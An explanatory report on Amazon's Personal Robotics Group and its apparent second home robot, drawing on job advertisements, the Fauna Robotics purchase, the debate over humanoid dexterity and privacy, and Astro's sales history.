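# Amazon's Personal Robotics Group and its second attempt at a home robot

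## What Amazon is reported to be building

Amazon's Personal Robotics Group develops robots for the home. Amazon has sold one home robot under its own name, Astro, which has wheels, a screen, cameras and the Alexa voice assistant. Amazon introduced Astro in September 2021, and it reached only a few thousand customers. In March 2026 Amazon bought Fauna Robotics, a New York startup that makes a small humanoid robot called Sprout, and made the startup part of the group. Amazon has not announced a second home robot of its own. What is publicly known about one comes from a news report, Amazon's remarks about the Fauna purchase, and about a year of job advertisements.

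On November 8, 2026, the American business broadcaster CNBC reported that Amazon had a team working on a new robot, based on the company's job postings and employee profiles. Amazon's postings called it a "new-to-world robot product", according to International Business Times' *Amazon's $1,450 Home Robot Never Really Took Off* (2026). In one engineering post, which Amazon has since taken down, the company described a robot that could find its way around a changing home and operate independently alongside family members. In another, it sought people to help make robots that are useful and enjoyable to interact with.

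Postings and profiles are good evidence that a company is hiring and of the skills it wants, but much weaker evidence of what it will sell. The phrase "new-to-world" may not mean much either, because Amazon often describes its robotics work in grand terms. It had advertised "entirely new product categories" in robotics the year before.

### Who is in the group, and since when

Νιάκα (2026), in *Amazon*, a Greek retelling of CNBC's story, reports that the group includes people who had worked on Astro and others from Lab126, the Amazon hardware laboratory that developed the Kindle, the Echo speakers and the failed Fire Phone. Coverage also places Fauna's staff of about 50 in the group. Νιάκα also mentions a robotics specialist from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), whom Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of the newsletter The Rundown Robotics, names as Luca Carlone.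 According to the digest, Amazon moved much of the Astro team onto the project earlier in 2026. Neither account gives Carlone's title or duties, and Amazon has not published a headcount for the group.

Amazon's Personal Robotics Group existed before the company bought Fauna. Amazon was advertising for doctoral students under the group's name by January 20, 2026 (Amazon, *Personal Robotics Group*, 2026), two months before the purchase and more than nine months before CNBC's report. Some of the November coverage nevertheless implied that Amazon was only then forming the team. Qureshi (2026), in *Amazon Assembles a New Home Robot Team After Astro*, wrote that the company "is assembling" a new group built around Fauna. Olivier (2026), in *Amazon veut remettre un robot dans votre salon*, was more accurate in describing a team that had been working for several months.

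The evidence favors the view that Amazon renamed the Astro team rather than setting up a new group, though it is not conclusive. Amazon introduced the group in the January advertisement as "the team behind Amazon Astro", and had used almost the same sentence on an older recruitment page, *Consumer Robotics*. It was already recruiting for new machines under that older name in August 2025. In a post live that month, *Senior Embedded Software Developer, Advanced Products; Consumer Robotics*, Amazon listed the team's earlier products as Astro and the Echo Show 10, a smart display that turns to follow its user. It also described work on "next-generation devices" that would combine mobility, sensing and artificial intelligence. Some successor to Astro was therefore probably under way by the summer of 2025, before the new name appeared.

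However, the newsletter said Amazon moved the Astro staff "onto the project", so a project may have existed apart from them. Amazon also mostly left out the line about Astro in the group's job advertisements from February 2026 onward. That could reflect a change in the team or merely a wish not to remind applicants of a product that sold poorly. Amazon has not publicly explained how the group began.

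### The Fauna purchase

Fauna opened in New York in February 2024, and its founders, Rob Cochran and Josh Merel, released Sprout in January 2026. Amazon closed its purchase of the company in the week before March 24, according to people familiar with the deal cited in Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Acquires Fauna Robotics, Entering Consumer Humanoid Field* (2026). An Amazon spokesperson confirmed the purchase to the trade publication The Robot Report on March 24. Neither company disclosed the price.

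Amazon bought a research product with a small customer base. Fauna sells Sprout for $50,000 to university and corporate laboratories, and Disney was among the first buyers, the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *Amazon buys Fauna Robotics, maker of the Sprout humanoid robot* (2026). The robot can dance, pick up a toy block and get up from a chair, but it cannot lift heavy objects. Wessling (2026) pointed out in *Amazon acquires humanoid developer Fauna Robotics* that Fauna supplies the basic movements and social behaviors and buyers write the applications, so Sprout is not a home robot for people who want help with their chores.

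Amazon's statements at the time were warm but did not promise a consumer product. The spokesperson told Wessling that the company's approach was "well thought-out and measured" and that it wanted to learn what personal robots could really do. Amazon praised Fauna's aim of building capable, safe and fun robots for everyone, cited its own experience in earning customers' trust in the home, and said it was eager to learn from the developers who use Sprout. Wessling noted that it was unclear whether Amazon meant to turn Sprout into a consumer product or to use Fauna's knowledge in a different machine.

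Cochran wrote in the company's announcement (Fauna Robotics, 2026) that Fauna would keep selling the Sprout Creator Edition to new buyers, continue supporting existing customers, and operate as "Fauna Robotics, an Amazon company". The founders and staff stayed in New York, while most of the Personal Robotics Group's advertised jobs are in Sunnyvale, California.

Less than a week before this purchase, Wessling reported, Amazon had acquired RIVR, which makes four-legged robots that carry parcels to the door. Amazon was therefore buying expertise in legged robots for more than one purpose that month, so its interest in them does not by itself reveal its plans for a home robot.

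### Four terms

The job advertisements are full of technical language, and four terms carry most of it.

*Manipulation* means grasping, moving and using objects, such as picking a sock off the floor. Astro could travel from room to room and carry small items in a compartment, but a person had to put them there.

*Autonomy* means that a robot carries out a task without a person steering it. The term describes how a robot does a particular task more than it describes the robot itself, since the same robot may walk across a room autonomously but need a human operator to open the refrigerator.

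*Teleoperation* is control of a robot by a person at a distance, often through a virtual-reality headset that shows the operator what the robot's cameras see. When a company films its robot folding a shirt, the film looks much the same whether software or a hidden operator is moving the hands. The Associated Press photographed Sprout displaying its dexterity in January 2026 and made clear in the caption that the robot was being operated remotely. Teleoperation is also used to collect training data. An operator performs a task many times through the robot, and engineers train a neural network to imitate the recorded movements.

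*Reinforcement learning* is training by trial and reward. To teach a robot to walk, engineers build a simulated copy of it and let a controller send commands to the simulated joints. They score the result, with points for moving forward and penalties for falling or wasting energy, and an algorithm adjusts the controller to make higher-scoring movements more likely. After a great many attempts, the simulated robot walks. Falls in simulation do no damage, but simulated motors, floors and sensors never quite match real ones, so a controller that works well in simulation may make the real robot stumble. Engineers call moving a controller from simulation to hardware sim-to-real transfer, and Amazon asked for experience with it in several of the group's job postings.

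### What the job advertisements reveal

The most detailed advertisement is about how a robot makes sense of a home. Any robot moving indoors must build a map while working out its position on it, and each task depends on the other. Amazon Science's *How does Astro localize itself in an ever-changing home?* explains that Astro did this with cameras, using a method called visual simultaneous localization and mapping. A purely geometric map records where surfaces are, which is enough to keep a robot from driving into them.

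In its job advertisement *Applied Scientist, Personal Robotics Group*, Amazon sought someone to work on "metric-semantic mapping", in which a map records the geometry of surfaces and labels the things they belong to. The advertisement mentions scene graphs, which store such a map as a network in which a cup, for example, is linked to the table it stands on, and the table to the kitchen. Amazon also wanted the map to handle change over time, since people and pets move around and objects such as the cup get moved. The sensors it named were depth cameras, which measure the distance to each point in the picture, and lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

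A robot needs to tell a cup from a bowl if it fetches or tidies, but has little need to if it only patrols, so this advertisement suggests an ambition beyond Astro's. It does not prove that the robot will have hands, because a labeled map would also help a robot without arms follow an instruction like "go and wait by the sofa". The advertisement includes the phrase "autonomous operation alongside family members" and resembles the deleted post described by CNBC so closely that the two may well be the same.

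By the middle of 2026 Amazon was advertising similar work under Fauna's name. Fauna Robotics sought one scientist to work on mapping and localization in "complex and dynamic home environments" and another to develop a robot's understanding of its surroundings. The second post refers to "a domestic robot", which is about as explicit as these posts get about where the robot is meant to be used. This suggests that Amazon has brought Fauna into the main effort instead of leaving it to sell Sprout separately.

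Amazon's hiring for navigation is a weaker clue to what it is building. *Applied Scientist, PRG (Personal Robotics Group)* (2026), a job listing dated March 13, describes a role getting robots around fixed and moving obstacles indoors. Amazon was open to methods ranging from classical path planning to foundation models, which are large neural networks trained on broad data and then adapted to particular jobs. Astro could already move about indoors, and better navigation would suit almost any home robot, on wheels or on legs.

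In its job post *Sr. Applied Scientist, PRG (Personal Robotics Group)* (2026), dated February 10, Amazon asked for experience with reinforcement learning for movement and with "whole-body manipulation". Whole-body manipulation means controlling the trunk, arms and legs together, so that a robot reaching for a shelf shifts its weight and does not topple. The post also covers natural-looking motion and "loco-manipulation", which means moving and handling things at once, such as holding a door open while walking through it. A robot on a stable wheeled base needs little of this, so the group was very probably working with legged robots before the Fauna deal closed.

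None of that proves that the product will have legs. A research team can learn a lot from a walking robot that its company never intends to sell, and much of the software for balance and reach would also work for arms on a wheeled base. Amazon's job listing *Sr. SDE, Simulation Infrastructure, Personal Robotics Group*, from about March 2026, leaves the matter open because it seeks simulation software for training and testing controllers "across multiple robot embodiments", meaning bodies of different shapes.

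There is stronger evidence that the robot would have hands of some kind. Amazon's *Senior Applied Scientist, Personal Robotics Group* (2026), also dated February 10, lists manipulation and foundation models for robots among the main duties. Amazon's *Senior Roboticist SDE, Personal Robotics Group* (2026), dated ten days later, is for a software engineer who would design the control systems for both manipulation and locomotion. The engineer would work with touch sensors and with sensors that measure force and torque, and would run control loops at least a thousand times a second. A robot that never handles anything would have little need for such equipment. None of the advertisements mentions a specific chore, so it is unclear what the hands would do or how capable they would be.

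The two posts also hint at cost and safety. In the first, Amazon warned applicants that homes present difficulties that warehouses do not, and that they would have to work around the limits of "consumer-grade sensors and actuators" (actuators are the motors that drive the joints). The company evidently expects to build with cheap parts. In the second, it listed as an advantage some knowledge of ISO 13482, the international safety standard for personal care robots, which companies do not usually worry about for a machine that will stay in the laboratory.

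Amazon's *Sr. Applied Scientist, Personal Robotics Group* (2026), a job posting dated March 19, concerns task planning, which is how a robot decides what to do next. A robot told to clear the table must break the order into steps: find the dishes, pick one up, carry it to the sink, and come back for the next. Amazon asked for experience with language models and with models that take in both pictures and text, which suggests a robot that accepts general instructions in ordinary words. The successful applicant would also design experiments to find where current methods fail and build benchmarks to measure improvement. This reads like research, and it would be unusual work for a team that was finishing a product.

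The group's work also includes teleoperation, although Qureshi contrasts the advertised autonomy with "simple teleoperation". In the advertisement for the simulation post, Amazon wanted better teleoperation tools, with guidance and live feedback for operators, so that it could collect training data faster. It is unclear from the advertisements whether Amazon would also have remote staff help a customer's robot when it gets into trouble at home.

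### How far along the product is

The most direct evidence comes from job posts for Fauna's New York office. Amazon's *Principal Product Manager*, from around May 2026, advertises a job running a "next-generation robot platform" whose purpose is "bridging our current developer platform and mass-market product". The current developer platform is presumably Sprout. The plan therefore includes three machines: Sprout, an intermediate robot to test whether the design can pass safety certification at a lower cost, and finally a mass-market product. Amazon wants the intermediate robot to meet the safety requirements for running unattended in homes. The manager would take it through "large-scale home deployments and data collection".

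The companion job post for hardware, Amazon's *Sr. Manager, Hardware Development, Fauna* (2026), is dated May 19. The manager must cut the cost of the robot's parts by more than 50 percent from the current platform and prepare a contract manufacturer to build "thousands of units". The post also calls for a lighter structure, cheaper molded and stamped components, and backup systems that keep the robot safe when something fails. The cost target cannot be converted into a price by halving Sprout's $50,000, because that figure is what laboratories pay, Amazon has not disclosed what the parts cost, and the target applies to the intermediate robot. A run of thousands would put that robot on about the same scale as Astro.

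These two job advertisements are the best evidence that Amazon intends to make a consumer product, not just fund research. They also suggest that its next robot may go into homes as a trial, some time before a mass-market version. Everything the advertisements describe is a goal. Amazon is seeking someone to achieve unattended operation, so it probably has not achieved it yet.

Amazon's *Principal UX Designer, Fauna* (2026) is a job post dated June 23 for a designer of the "user experience". Fauna Robotics wanted this person to define "what it feels like to live with a Fauna robot", including how the robot earns trust and expresses character. The team works on making robots feel like companions. The Sunnyvale posts mention touch sensors and task planners, so it is somewhat unclear whether the robot is mainly a helper or mainly a companion. The post for the designer also includes the phrase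 "as the product moves toward launch", which is the closest any of these texts comes to a schedule, but it gives no year.

Earlier in the year, the group may not have settled on a product. Amazon's March 10 job posting for a product manager listed identifying new product opportunities and writing requirements among the duties (Amazon, 2026). This is weak evidence, though, because nearly all product managers have such duties.

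The same caution applies to all the advertisements, because recruiters reuse text. For example, the simulation advertisement repeats, word for word, a sentence from the navigation advertisement about evaluating and adapting navigation methods, which has little to do with building simulators. Single phrases therefore deserve less weight than themes that recur across several advertisements, such as manipulation, safety certification and the home. An advertisement also shows only what Amazon intended at the time, not whether it filled the job or continued the work. According to Νιάκα's account of CNBC's reporting, there were also openings for support engineers for Fauna's robots, but they could just as easily serve laboratories that already own a Sprout as future households.

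### What Amazon has not disclosed

Amazon has not revealed what the robot will look like, which household tasks it might perform or when customers could buy it, according to International Business Times. It has not given a price either. In the November coverage, Amazon said that it still supports customers who own the household version of Astro, International Business Times reported. An Amazon spokesperson also attributed the Fauna purchase to a commitment to "tackling the challenges that can unlock the personal robotics category", according to Newsroom America. That commitment is to a category of products and does not require Amazon to release this robot.

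Amazon appears to have said nothing more in public since November 8. Six days after CNBC's report, Olivier wrote that Amazon might want to sell a companion robot, a domestic assistant or both, but still had not said which.

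## The cases for and against a second attempt

Amazon has not described its robot, so hardly anyone has argued about that specific machine. Supporters and critics argue about humanoids in general, Astro or Sprout, and their points apply to Amazon's project only as far as it resembles one of those. Several of these people also have money or a career at stake.

### The case for trying again

The main argument for a second attempt is that Astro came too early and the technology has since caught up. Daniel Rausch, Amazon's vice president for Alexa and Echo, explained the change in a podcast interview, Automated's *Daniel Rausch on How Alexa Was Rebuilt for the AI Era* (2026). For decades, Rausch said, engineers programmed robots with rules. To have an arm take a bolt from a cup and fit it into an assembly, they wrote out every movement. They also had to make sure that the bolt lay the same way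 each time and that the assembly arrived within millimeters of the same spot. That is possible in a factory but not in a home, where objects such as socks are left in unpredictable positions, which is one reason home robots never got much further than vacuuming the floor.

Engineers now train neural networks instead, often by reinforcement learning, and these networks can handle some variation that nobody specified in advance. Rausch said that an arm trained this way can generalize from one job to any task of picking things up and putting them down, and he spoke of a "golden age in robotics". His job does not cover Astro, though, and he was describing the field, not results from the Personal Robotics Group.

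Fushman (2026), in *Fauna Robotics + Amazon*, makes a similar case for the whole machine. Fushman, who works for Kleiner Perkins, a venture capital firm that invested in Fauna, names three advances that came together: better motor control, better perception and foundation models. In robotics, a foundation model is often a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction in words and produces movements. If engineers can adapt one such network to many tasks, they do not have to program each chore separately, and they can improve a robot after a customer has bought it.

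Fushman also has faith in the founders. Merel researched legged movement at Google DeepMind and Meta, and Cochran had brought products to market in several industries. Kleiner Perkins has an interest in praising Fauna, which it had backed since 2025, and it published the post on the day Amazon confirmed the purchase. Fushman says Fauna's work could power one of the most significant computing platforms of the next decade, but he gives no test results.

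Supporters also think that engineers can make a walking robot safe around children by keeping it small and soft. Sprout weighs 22.7 kg. Wessling reported that it has a soft exterior and few gaps that could pinch a finger. Its motors are compliant, meaning they give way when someone pushes against them. The Next Web's *Amazon acquires Fauna Robotics and its approachable humanoid Sprout* (2026) describes Sprout as meant to stand next to a child rather than behind a safety cage.

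The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a critic of humanoids, explains the physics behind this in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*. Multiplying every length of a robot by *s* multiplies its mass by *s*³, so a robot twice as tall has eight times the mass and, at the same speed, eight times the energy when it hits something. Scaled up to 1.7 m, Sprout would weigh about 91 kg. Brooks advises people to stay three meters away from a full-size humanoid while it walks, but calls half-size ones "safe-ish". He does not see smaller humanoids as a solution, however, because makers chose the human shape so that the robots could do human tasks in spaces built for people, and he thinks that requires a full-size body.

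Amazon also has advantages that a startup lacks. Rausch said the company has sold more than half a billion devices with Alexa, and customers have connected more than half a billion smart-home devices to it. A new robot would arrive in many homes where Alexa already controls the lights and locks. Rausch also said that people who switched to Alexa+, the version built on large language models, used their smart-home devices 50 percent more after a month, because everyone in the household could say what they wanted. That is Amazon's own figure and it concerns lamps and doorbells, but a robot that takes spoken orders would also depend on people being able to say what they want. Amazon could also sell and deliver the robot itself. The spokesperson who confirmed the Fauna purchase to Wessling mentioned Amazon's retail business, devices business and robotics expertise together.

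Most of that expertise comes from warehouses. Amazon bought the warehouse robot maker Kiva Systems in 2012 and had deployed more than a million robots by July 2025, according to TechRadar's *Amazon cans a major warehouse robotics project*. Some newer robots have abilities that would be useful in a home. For example, *Amazon's new Proteus warehouse robot is fully autonomous* (Dent, 2026) reported that workers can now direct the Proteus robot in plain language. A warehouse is still much easier for a robot than a house, as Amazon warned applicants to the Personal Robotics Group.

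None of this settles what the robot would be for, but Amazon may not need to know yet. The Rundown Robotics' *Amazon now has a kid-sized humanoid* interprets the Fauna purchase as a plan to build a community of developers first and choose the use later. Cochran had told Wessling's publication that Fauna hoped to give people the tools to start building interesting applications, which is compatible with that interpretation. If laboratories try many uses for Sprout, Amazon can build a product around whichever one catches on. According to The Next Web, the strategy chief of Boston Dynamics, a robot maker and one of Sprout's first customers, said the machine let you "see the future a little bit".

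### The argument about hands

Brooks published the essay on September 26, 2025. He co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and has built robots for decades, including two humanoid models that his company Rethink Robotics sold to factories. He too has a stake in the debate, because his present company makes wheeled warehouse robots. He complains that investors have asked him why he bothers when humanoids are about to take over.

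Brooks and humanoid makers agree that a human-shaped robot makes economic sense only if it can do the jobs people do, which requires it to be about as good with its hands as people are. Engineers have worked on robot dexterity since 1961, when Heinrich Ernst at MIT had a computer-controlled arm stack blocks. The most common robot hand is still the parallel-jaw gripper of the 1960s, which has two fingers that move together and apart. According to Brooks, nobody has yet made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industry.

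Humanoid companies hope to solve the problem with data. Brooks writes that in 2025 Figure and Tesla were both planning to train their robots on video of people using their hands. Tesla had workers wear helmets and backpacks fitted with five cameras while doing tasks such as folding a T-shirt. The hope seems reasonable because neural networks trained on enormous amounts of data had already transformed speech recognition, image labeling and language.

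Brooks's main argument concerns why those three successes happened. In each case, he says, engineers put the raw data into a suitable form before the learning began:

- For speech, they cut the sound into short frames, typically 25 milliseconds long, and split each frame into frequency bands. Much of this came from telephone engineers, who had worked out which parts of a voice a listener needs.
- For images, they kept neighboring pixels together and built networks that recognize the same pattern anywhere in the picture. The design imitates cells that biologists had found in the visual cortex of cats and monkeys.
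- For language, they broke text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turned each token into a long list of numbers that places it near tokens with similar uses. In GPT-3 the list had 12,288 numbers.

People could do this because they already had ways to record sound, pictures and words, send them elsewhere and play them back. They have no such technology for touch, so nobody can record what a hand feels while it buttons a shirt and replay it for someone else. Engineers therefore do not know what form touch data should take, and video does not contain it.

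To show that hands need touch, Brooks cites films from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips are anesthetized, but she can still see everything and feel the forces in her muscles. She fails many times to pick up a match, stops to straighten the ones in the box, and takes about four times as long. She does eventually light the match, so the films show that touch makes such work much faster and more reliable, but not that the work is impossible without it. Johansson's earlier research put the number of touch receptors in the hairless skin of a hand at about 17,000, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger.

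Teleoperation gives somewhat better data than video, but it has the same gap. Brooks cites a list of its weaknesses by a colleague, Benjie Holson. Operators generally cannot feel the forces at the robot's wrists or what its fingers touch, and they can do little with the fingers beyond opening and closing them. The resulting movements are accurate to perhaps one to three centimeters. Folding towels needs none of the missing abilities, so a video of a robot doing it is poor evidence that the robot could do other chores. Holson proposed harder tests that an eight-year-old could pass, such as hanging up a dress shirt with one sleeve inside out or cleaning peanut butter off one's own hand.

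Brooks also suspects that companies are training robots to learn the wrong thing. In reinforcement learning, a robot usually learns a policy, a rule that maps its current sensor readings directly to an action. People seem to follow a plan, such as finding the sleeve and then pulling it through, and use touch to adjust it as they go. He makes this argument more tentatively than the one about touch.

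He concludes that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. He bases that estimate on a rule of thumb about how long laboratory results take to reach the market, not on the argument about touch. He still expects plenty of so-called humanoids within fifteen years, but with wheels instead of feet and, in many cases, simple grippers instead of hands. Amazon's job advertisements are equally consistent with that kind of machine and with one that has legs.

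### Replies to Brooks

Brooks quotes a direct answer from Figure, one of the companies he criticizes, which maintains that humanoids have a special advantage in learning from video because "their perspectives and kinematics mirror our own". A robot with a head, two arms and two hands can copy a person's movements almost joint for joint, which a robot of another shape cannot. This explains how video could teach a robot where to put its hands, but not how the robot would learn how hard to squeeze.

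A reader of the essay raised a better objection. Large language models mastered language from text alone, which skeptics had thought impossible because words refer to things a computer has never seen or felt. Enough video might similarly teach robots to use their hands. But the same reader pointed out that the internet provided the text, and there is no comparable store of data on dexterity. Brooks would probably add that writing already contains what one person needs to understand another, whereas a video of a hand leaves out what the hand feels.

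Other readers questioned whether touch is necessary. One cited a woman born without it who lives independently and holds a job. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from other people's and well short of what factory work or nursing requires. Another suggested that robots could make up for missing touch with infrared, ultrasound and other sensors. Brooks did not object, and said he was arguing only against the plan to rely on ordinary color cameras.

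This concession matters for Amazon, which does not rely on cameras alone. In 2025 it deployed Vulcan, a two-armed warehouse robot that can sense the objects it handles (TechBriefly, 2026), and the Personal Robotics Group has advertised for engineers to work with touch and force sensors. Brooks's argument about video therefore does not apply to Amazon as it did to Tesla and Figure in 2025. But he also claims more broadly that nobody yet knows how to capture and use touch well enough for general housework. That claim still applies to Amazon, because buttoning a shirt requires a much more capable hand and sense of touch than pushing items into a storage bin.

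Brooks had written that humanoids balance by putting a great deal of energy into their legs, which can hit someone hard if the robot falls anyway. Only one reply on this point appears to come from a robot developer. The commenter, who seems to work on Agility Robotics' warehouse humanoid, Digit, said the company keeps the robot physically separate from workers for now. The commenter called a 24-month plan for a robot that could safely leave its enclosure in industrial settings "a conservative timeline". Brooks, who had once stood too close to a Digit when it fell, advised readers not to expect this soon. Even on the developer's schedule, full-size walking robots would not work next to trained workers until late 2027, and it would be longer before they could be around toddlers.

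Brooks has not changed his position since. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported the same argument in February 2026, when investors were putting billions of dollars into humanoids. But the essay is more than a year old and makes a prediction about a fast-moving field, so results from real homes would test it better than further debate.

### The commercial case against

Critics argue that even a robot that works well might not sell, because nobody has found a household task for which people would pay the price of a robot. In *A Robot For Your Soul*, Amer quotes a TechCrunch journalist who liked Astro but thought it was a solution still looking for a problem. At the time, Amazon was offering Astro to a limited number of people for about $1,000 and asking them how they would use it. According to The Rundown Robotics, Amazon plans to get its next robot to developers first and find a use for it later.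 A skeptic would see this as the same mistake with a more expensive machine.

Supporters can answer that electronics prices fall, but Brooks does not expect that to help much. Computers became cheap because engineers could keep shrinking the parts, but a motor that has to lift a pan cannot shrink in the same way. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes Brooks as guessing that today's machines may be about four times as large as they need to be, which would eventually allow prices to fall to a quarter of their current level, but no lower. This rough guess leaves out the savings from mass production.

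Robots also make work for their owners. One reader of Brooks's essay, from a household of two people aged 72 and 62, keeps a small wheeled research robot at home and has to rescue it almost every week. The reader saw no case for even a safe humanoid there. This is a single anecdote about a machine not built for consumers, but a home robot has to save its owner more time than it takes up, and a count of the chores it can do doesn't include the time spent looking after it.

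The other commercial doubt is whether Amazon would keep supporting a second robot. The company gave up on the Fire Phone, and it ended a version of Astro for businesses less than a year after launching it in 2023. International Business Times, citing CNBC, reported that some owners of the household version now worry about its long-term future. People who expect Amazon to abandon a new robot may not buy one, and weak sales would give the company a reason to end it.

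Critics can also point to Blue Jay, a warehouse robot that Amazon dropped within months. Amazon announced it in October 2025 in *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon’s latest robotics and AI technology* (Greenawalt, 2025). Blue Jay coordinated several arms to pick, store and sort items in one workspace instead of three. Amazon was then testing it at a site in South Carolina, where it could handle about 75 percent of the types of item the company stocks. Engineers had taken it from concept to production in just over a year, compared with three years or more for earlier systems, by testing dozens of prototypes in simulation.

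Amazon stopped using its Blue Jay warehouse robot in January 2026. *Amazon Abandons Blue Jay Warehouse Robot In Less Than Six Months* (Sen, 2026) relays Business Insider's explanation that the robot was expensive, complicated to manufacture and difficult to put into service. The Verge's *Amazon shelves Blue Jay robotics system* adds that it did not suit the smaller same-day delivery sites that Amazon had come to prefer. On February 25, Amazon added a note to its original announcement confirming that Blue Jay was out of use and that the underlying technology would continue to support the company's employees. Amazon moved the robot's staff to other robotics projects.

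In *Amazon quietly cancels Blue Jay warehouse robot months after debut*, Jacobs takes the cancellation as a sign that AI advances faster in software than in physical machines. That seems right, and it weakens one of the arguments for a new home robot. Simulation let Amazon design Blue Jay quickly but did not make it cheap to build or useful in the buildings where Amazon needed it. Blue Jay is weak evidence of how Amazon treats customers, though, because Amazon was its own customer and no household lost anything. Dropping a costly prototype early is also often sensible.

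There is also evidence of Amazon's persistence. It has supported the household Astro for five years despite tiny sales. It also agreed to buy iRobot for $1.7 billion, but abandoned the deal in January 2024 because of regulators and paid $94 million in fees, according to Newsroom America. mobiFlip's *Amazon plant einen neuen Alexa-Roboter* (2026) describes Panos Panay, who runs Amazon's devices business, as still believing in home robots. Panay himself was more guarded in March 2025, when he promised a great robot "if a robot is part of that", referring to his plans for Alexa, in TechRadar's *Amazon's Panos Panay teases future Alexa+ devices from speakers to possible wearables*.

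### The objection to the camera

Some people would not want the robot however well it worked, because it would be a camera connected to Amazon that moves around their home. A smart speaker stays where its owner puts it, but a robot has to look at every room it enters, and the more capable it becomes, the more it has to recognize about the people and things there. Gaming and Leisure saw Astro as evidence that Amazon wants its devices in every corner of the house. Amazon makes its money by selling things, and Wired's *Amazon wants its home robot, Astro, to anticipate your every need* reported that the company regards home robots as a powerful way to anticipate what customers want. The Verge's *Amazon is hijacking our emotions to put robots in our homes* (2021) adds that people readily grow attached to anything with eyes, so they may accept a charming robot even if they would refuse a plain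 camera. Asked about privacy and Alexa in general, Rausch told Automated that customers can see what Alexa has heard, delete it and decide whether Amazon may use it for training. Those controls apply only to recordings, so they do not help someone who objects to having the robot in the home at all.

### Companion or machine for chores

People on both sides often assume they know what the robot is for, so they end up arguing about different things. Amazon's original idea was practical. By its account, the people at an early meeting about Astro agreed that every home would one day have at least one robot helping with everyday tasks. Yet Amazon also gave Astro animated eyes and a personality, and Hae Won Park, an MIT researcher who worked on it, told the company that she had decided early in life to build something that could become a companion.

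Accounts of Fauna's robot, Sprout, also differ on its purpose. Bloomberg Law reported that Fauna sees Sprout handling chores, but Wessling wrote that it is not a robot for chores, and the Associated Press described it as more about fun than heavy lifting. These accounts are compatible if Fauna can sell a sociable robot now and hopes it will do chores later.

The best argument for a companion robot is that it can be built before robot hands improve. Kate Darling, in *Robot companions are on their way, but don't worry*, compares robots with dogs, which people first kept as guards and later treated as family. She notes that Astro's main function was security, but companionship may eventually become the reason for having a household robot. If so, Brooks's argument about dexterity hardly matters, and Sprout's small, soft body and moving eyebrows are what the product needs. But a companion has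 to stay interesting after the first few weeks, so The Verge's complaint about charm fully applies. Selling an artificial friend may also be awkward for Amazon, since Rausch said that Alexa is meant to help people put their human relationships first.

A robot that does chores is easier to justify buying, since most people would like to do less housework, but it is much harder to build. It needs hands that can handle thousands of different objects, enough strength to lift a full laundry basket, and enough height to work at a kitchen counter, which is only slightly lower than the top of Sprout's head. A bigger, stronger robot also loses some of the safety that comes from being small.

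Amazon could take a middle course and give the robot a chore that needs no hands. *CEO of Labrador Systems* (Scallon, 2022) describes the Labrador Retriever, a robot that carries heavy loads such as laundry, groceries or dishes around the house and keeps things within its owner's reach. Amazon's Alexa Fund invested in Labrador Systems. For someone who has difficulty walking or lifting, such a robot could be more useful than one that folds shirts badly. It would also be less ambitious than the work described in Amazon's recent job advertisements, which includes manipulation.

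### Where the two sides disagree about facts

Some of the dispute is about values, and no experiment will tell people whether they ought to want an artificial companion. Much of it, however, depends on questions that evidence can answer:

- Why did Astro reach so few people? If it could do too little, better technology may help. If people did not want a robot from Amazon in the house, it will not.
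- Can a robot do useful chores in a home it has never seen, without a hidden operator, and how often does someone have to step in?
- Which chores need a sense of touch, and are the others worth paying for?
- Can one body be light and soft enough to be safe beside a child, and still tall and strong enough to be useful?
- How cheaply can Amazon build such a robot in the thousands, and then in the millions?
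- Do people keep using a sociable robot once the novelty has worn off?
- How many households would let an Amazon camera move freely through their rooms, and would they change their minds if it did the laundry?

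## What Astro's record shows

Amazon never put Astro on general sale, so low sales alone do not show that people rejected it. People may not have wanted the robot, it may not have been good enough to sell widely, or Amazon may have lost interest. The forecast for a successor depends on which explanation is right. If Amazon lost interest, for instance, it might drop even a much better robot.

### From Vesta to Astro

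Amazon began work on the robot around the start of 2017. Anthony Robson, one of its first product managers, said in an Amazon profile at launch that he had spent almost five years working only on Astro, which was an early concept when he arrived. International Business Times describes robots for everyday life as an ambition of Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos. The public first heard of the project in April 2018 from a Bloomberg story, reprinted in Fortune as *Amazon’s Next Top Secret Project Could Be a Robot That Follows You* (2018). The code name was Vesta, after the Roman goddess of the hearth.

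By March 2021, more than 800 people were working on Vesta, Lab126's biggest hardware project in years, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon reported to have 800+ employees working on Vesta home robot* (2021), which relayed a Business Insider report. Some of the staff expected it to fail. Amazon had changed its strategy and missed launch dates, and one person said colleagues feared "another Fire Phone", The Independent's *Amazon is working on a strange robot for your home* reported.

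Business Insider spoke to six people on the project and saw an internal document. According to Tom's Guide's *Amazon Vesta robot just leaked*, Vesta was by then a late prototype that Amazon might offer only by invitation. Amazon was considering this six months before the launch, so the restriction did not begin as a response to weak orders.

Amazon introduced Astro on September 28, 2021. Invited customers would pay $999.99, including six months of a Ring home-security subscription, and the regular price would be $1,449.99. Amazon sold the robot through Day 1 Editions, its program for testing ambitious products with a limited number of customers. The company had earlier offered an Alexa ring and Alexa glasses by invitation. It discontinued the ring but put the glasses on general sale.

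In *Meet Astro, Amazon's new robot that follows its humans around the house* (Vanian, 2021), Amazon vice president Charlie Tritschler said the company had already built "well over 1,000" Astros and considered the robot "version one". He added that nobody had asked for the Kindle or Alexa either. Bloomberg's *Amazon's Astro Home Robot Remains Elusive Six Months After Debut* (2022) cited people familiar with the matter who said Amazon had shipped at most a few hundred by February 2022. Reporters searching YouTube, Twitter and Instagram found only two people who had posted videos of their Astros. An Amazon spokesman said that invitation requests and orders were well above expectations and that shipments were going to plan, but gave no numbers.

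Dave Limp, then head of Amazon's devices business, later blamed the slow start on parts shortages. Shortages probably slowed production, but they don't fully explain the delay, because Amazon had built more robots by September than it had delivered by February. Many of the first thousand may have been test machines, since Amazon had tried Astro for hundreds of thousands of hours in employees' homes and in offices.

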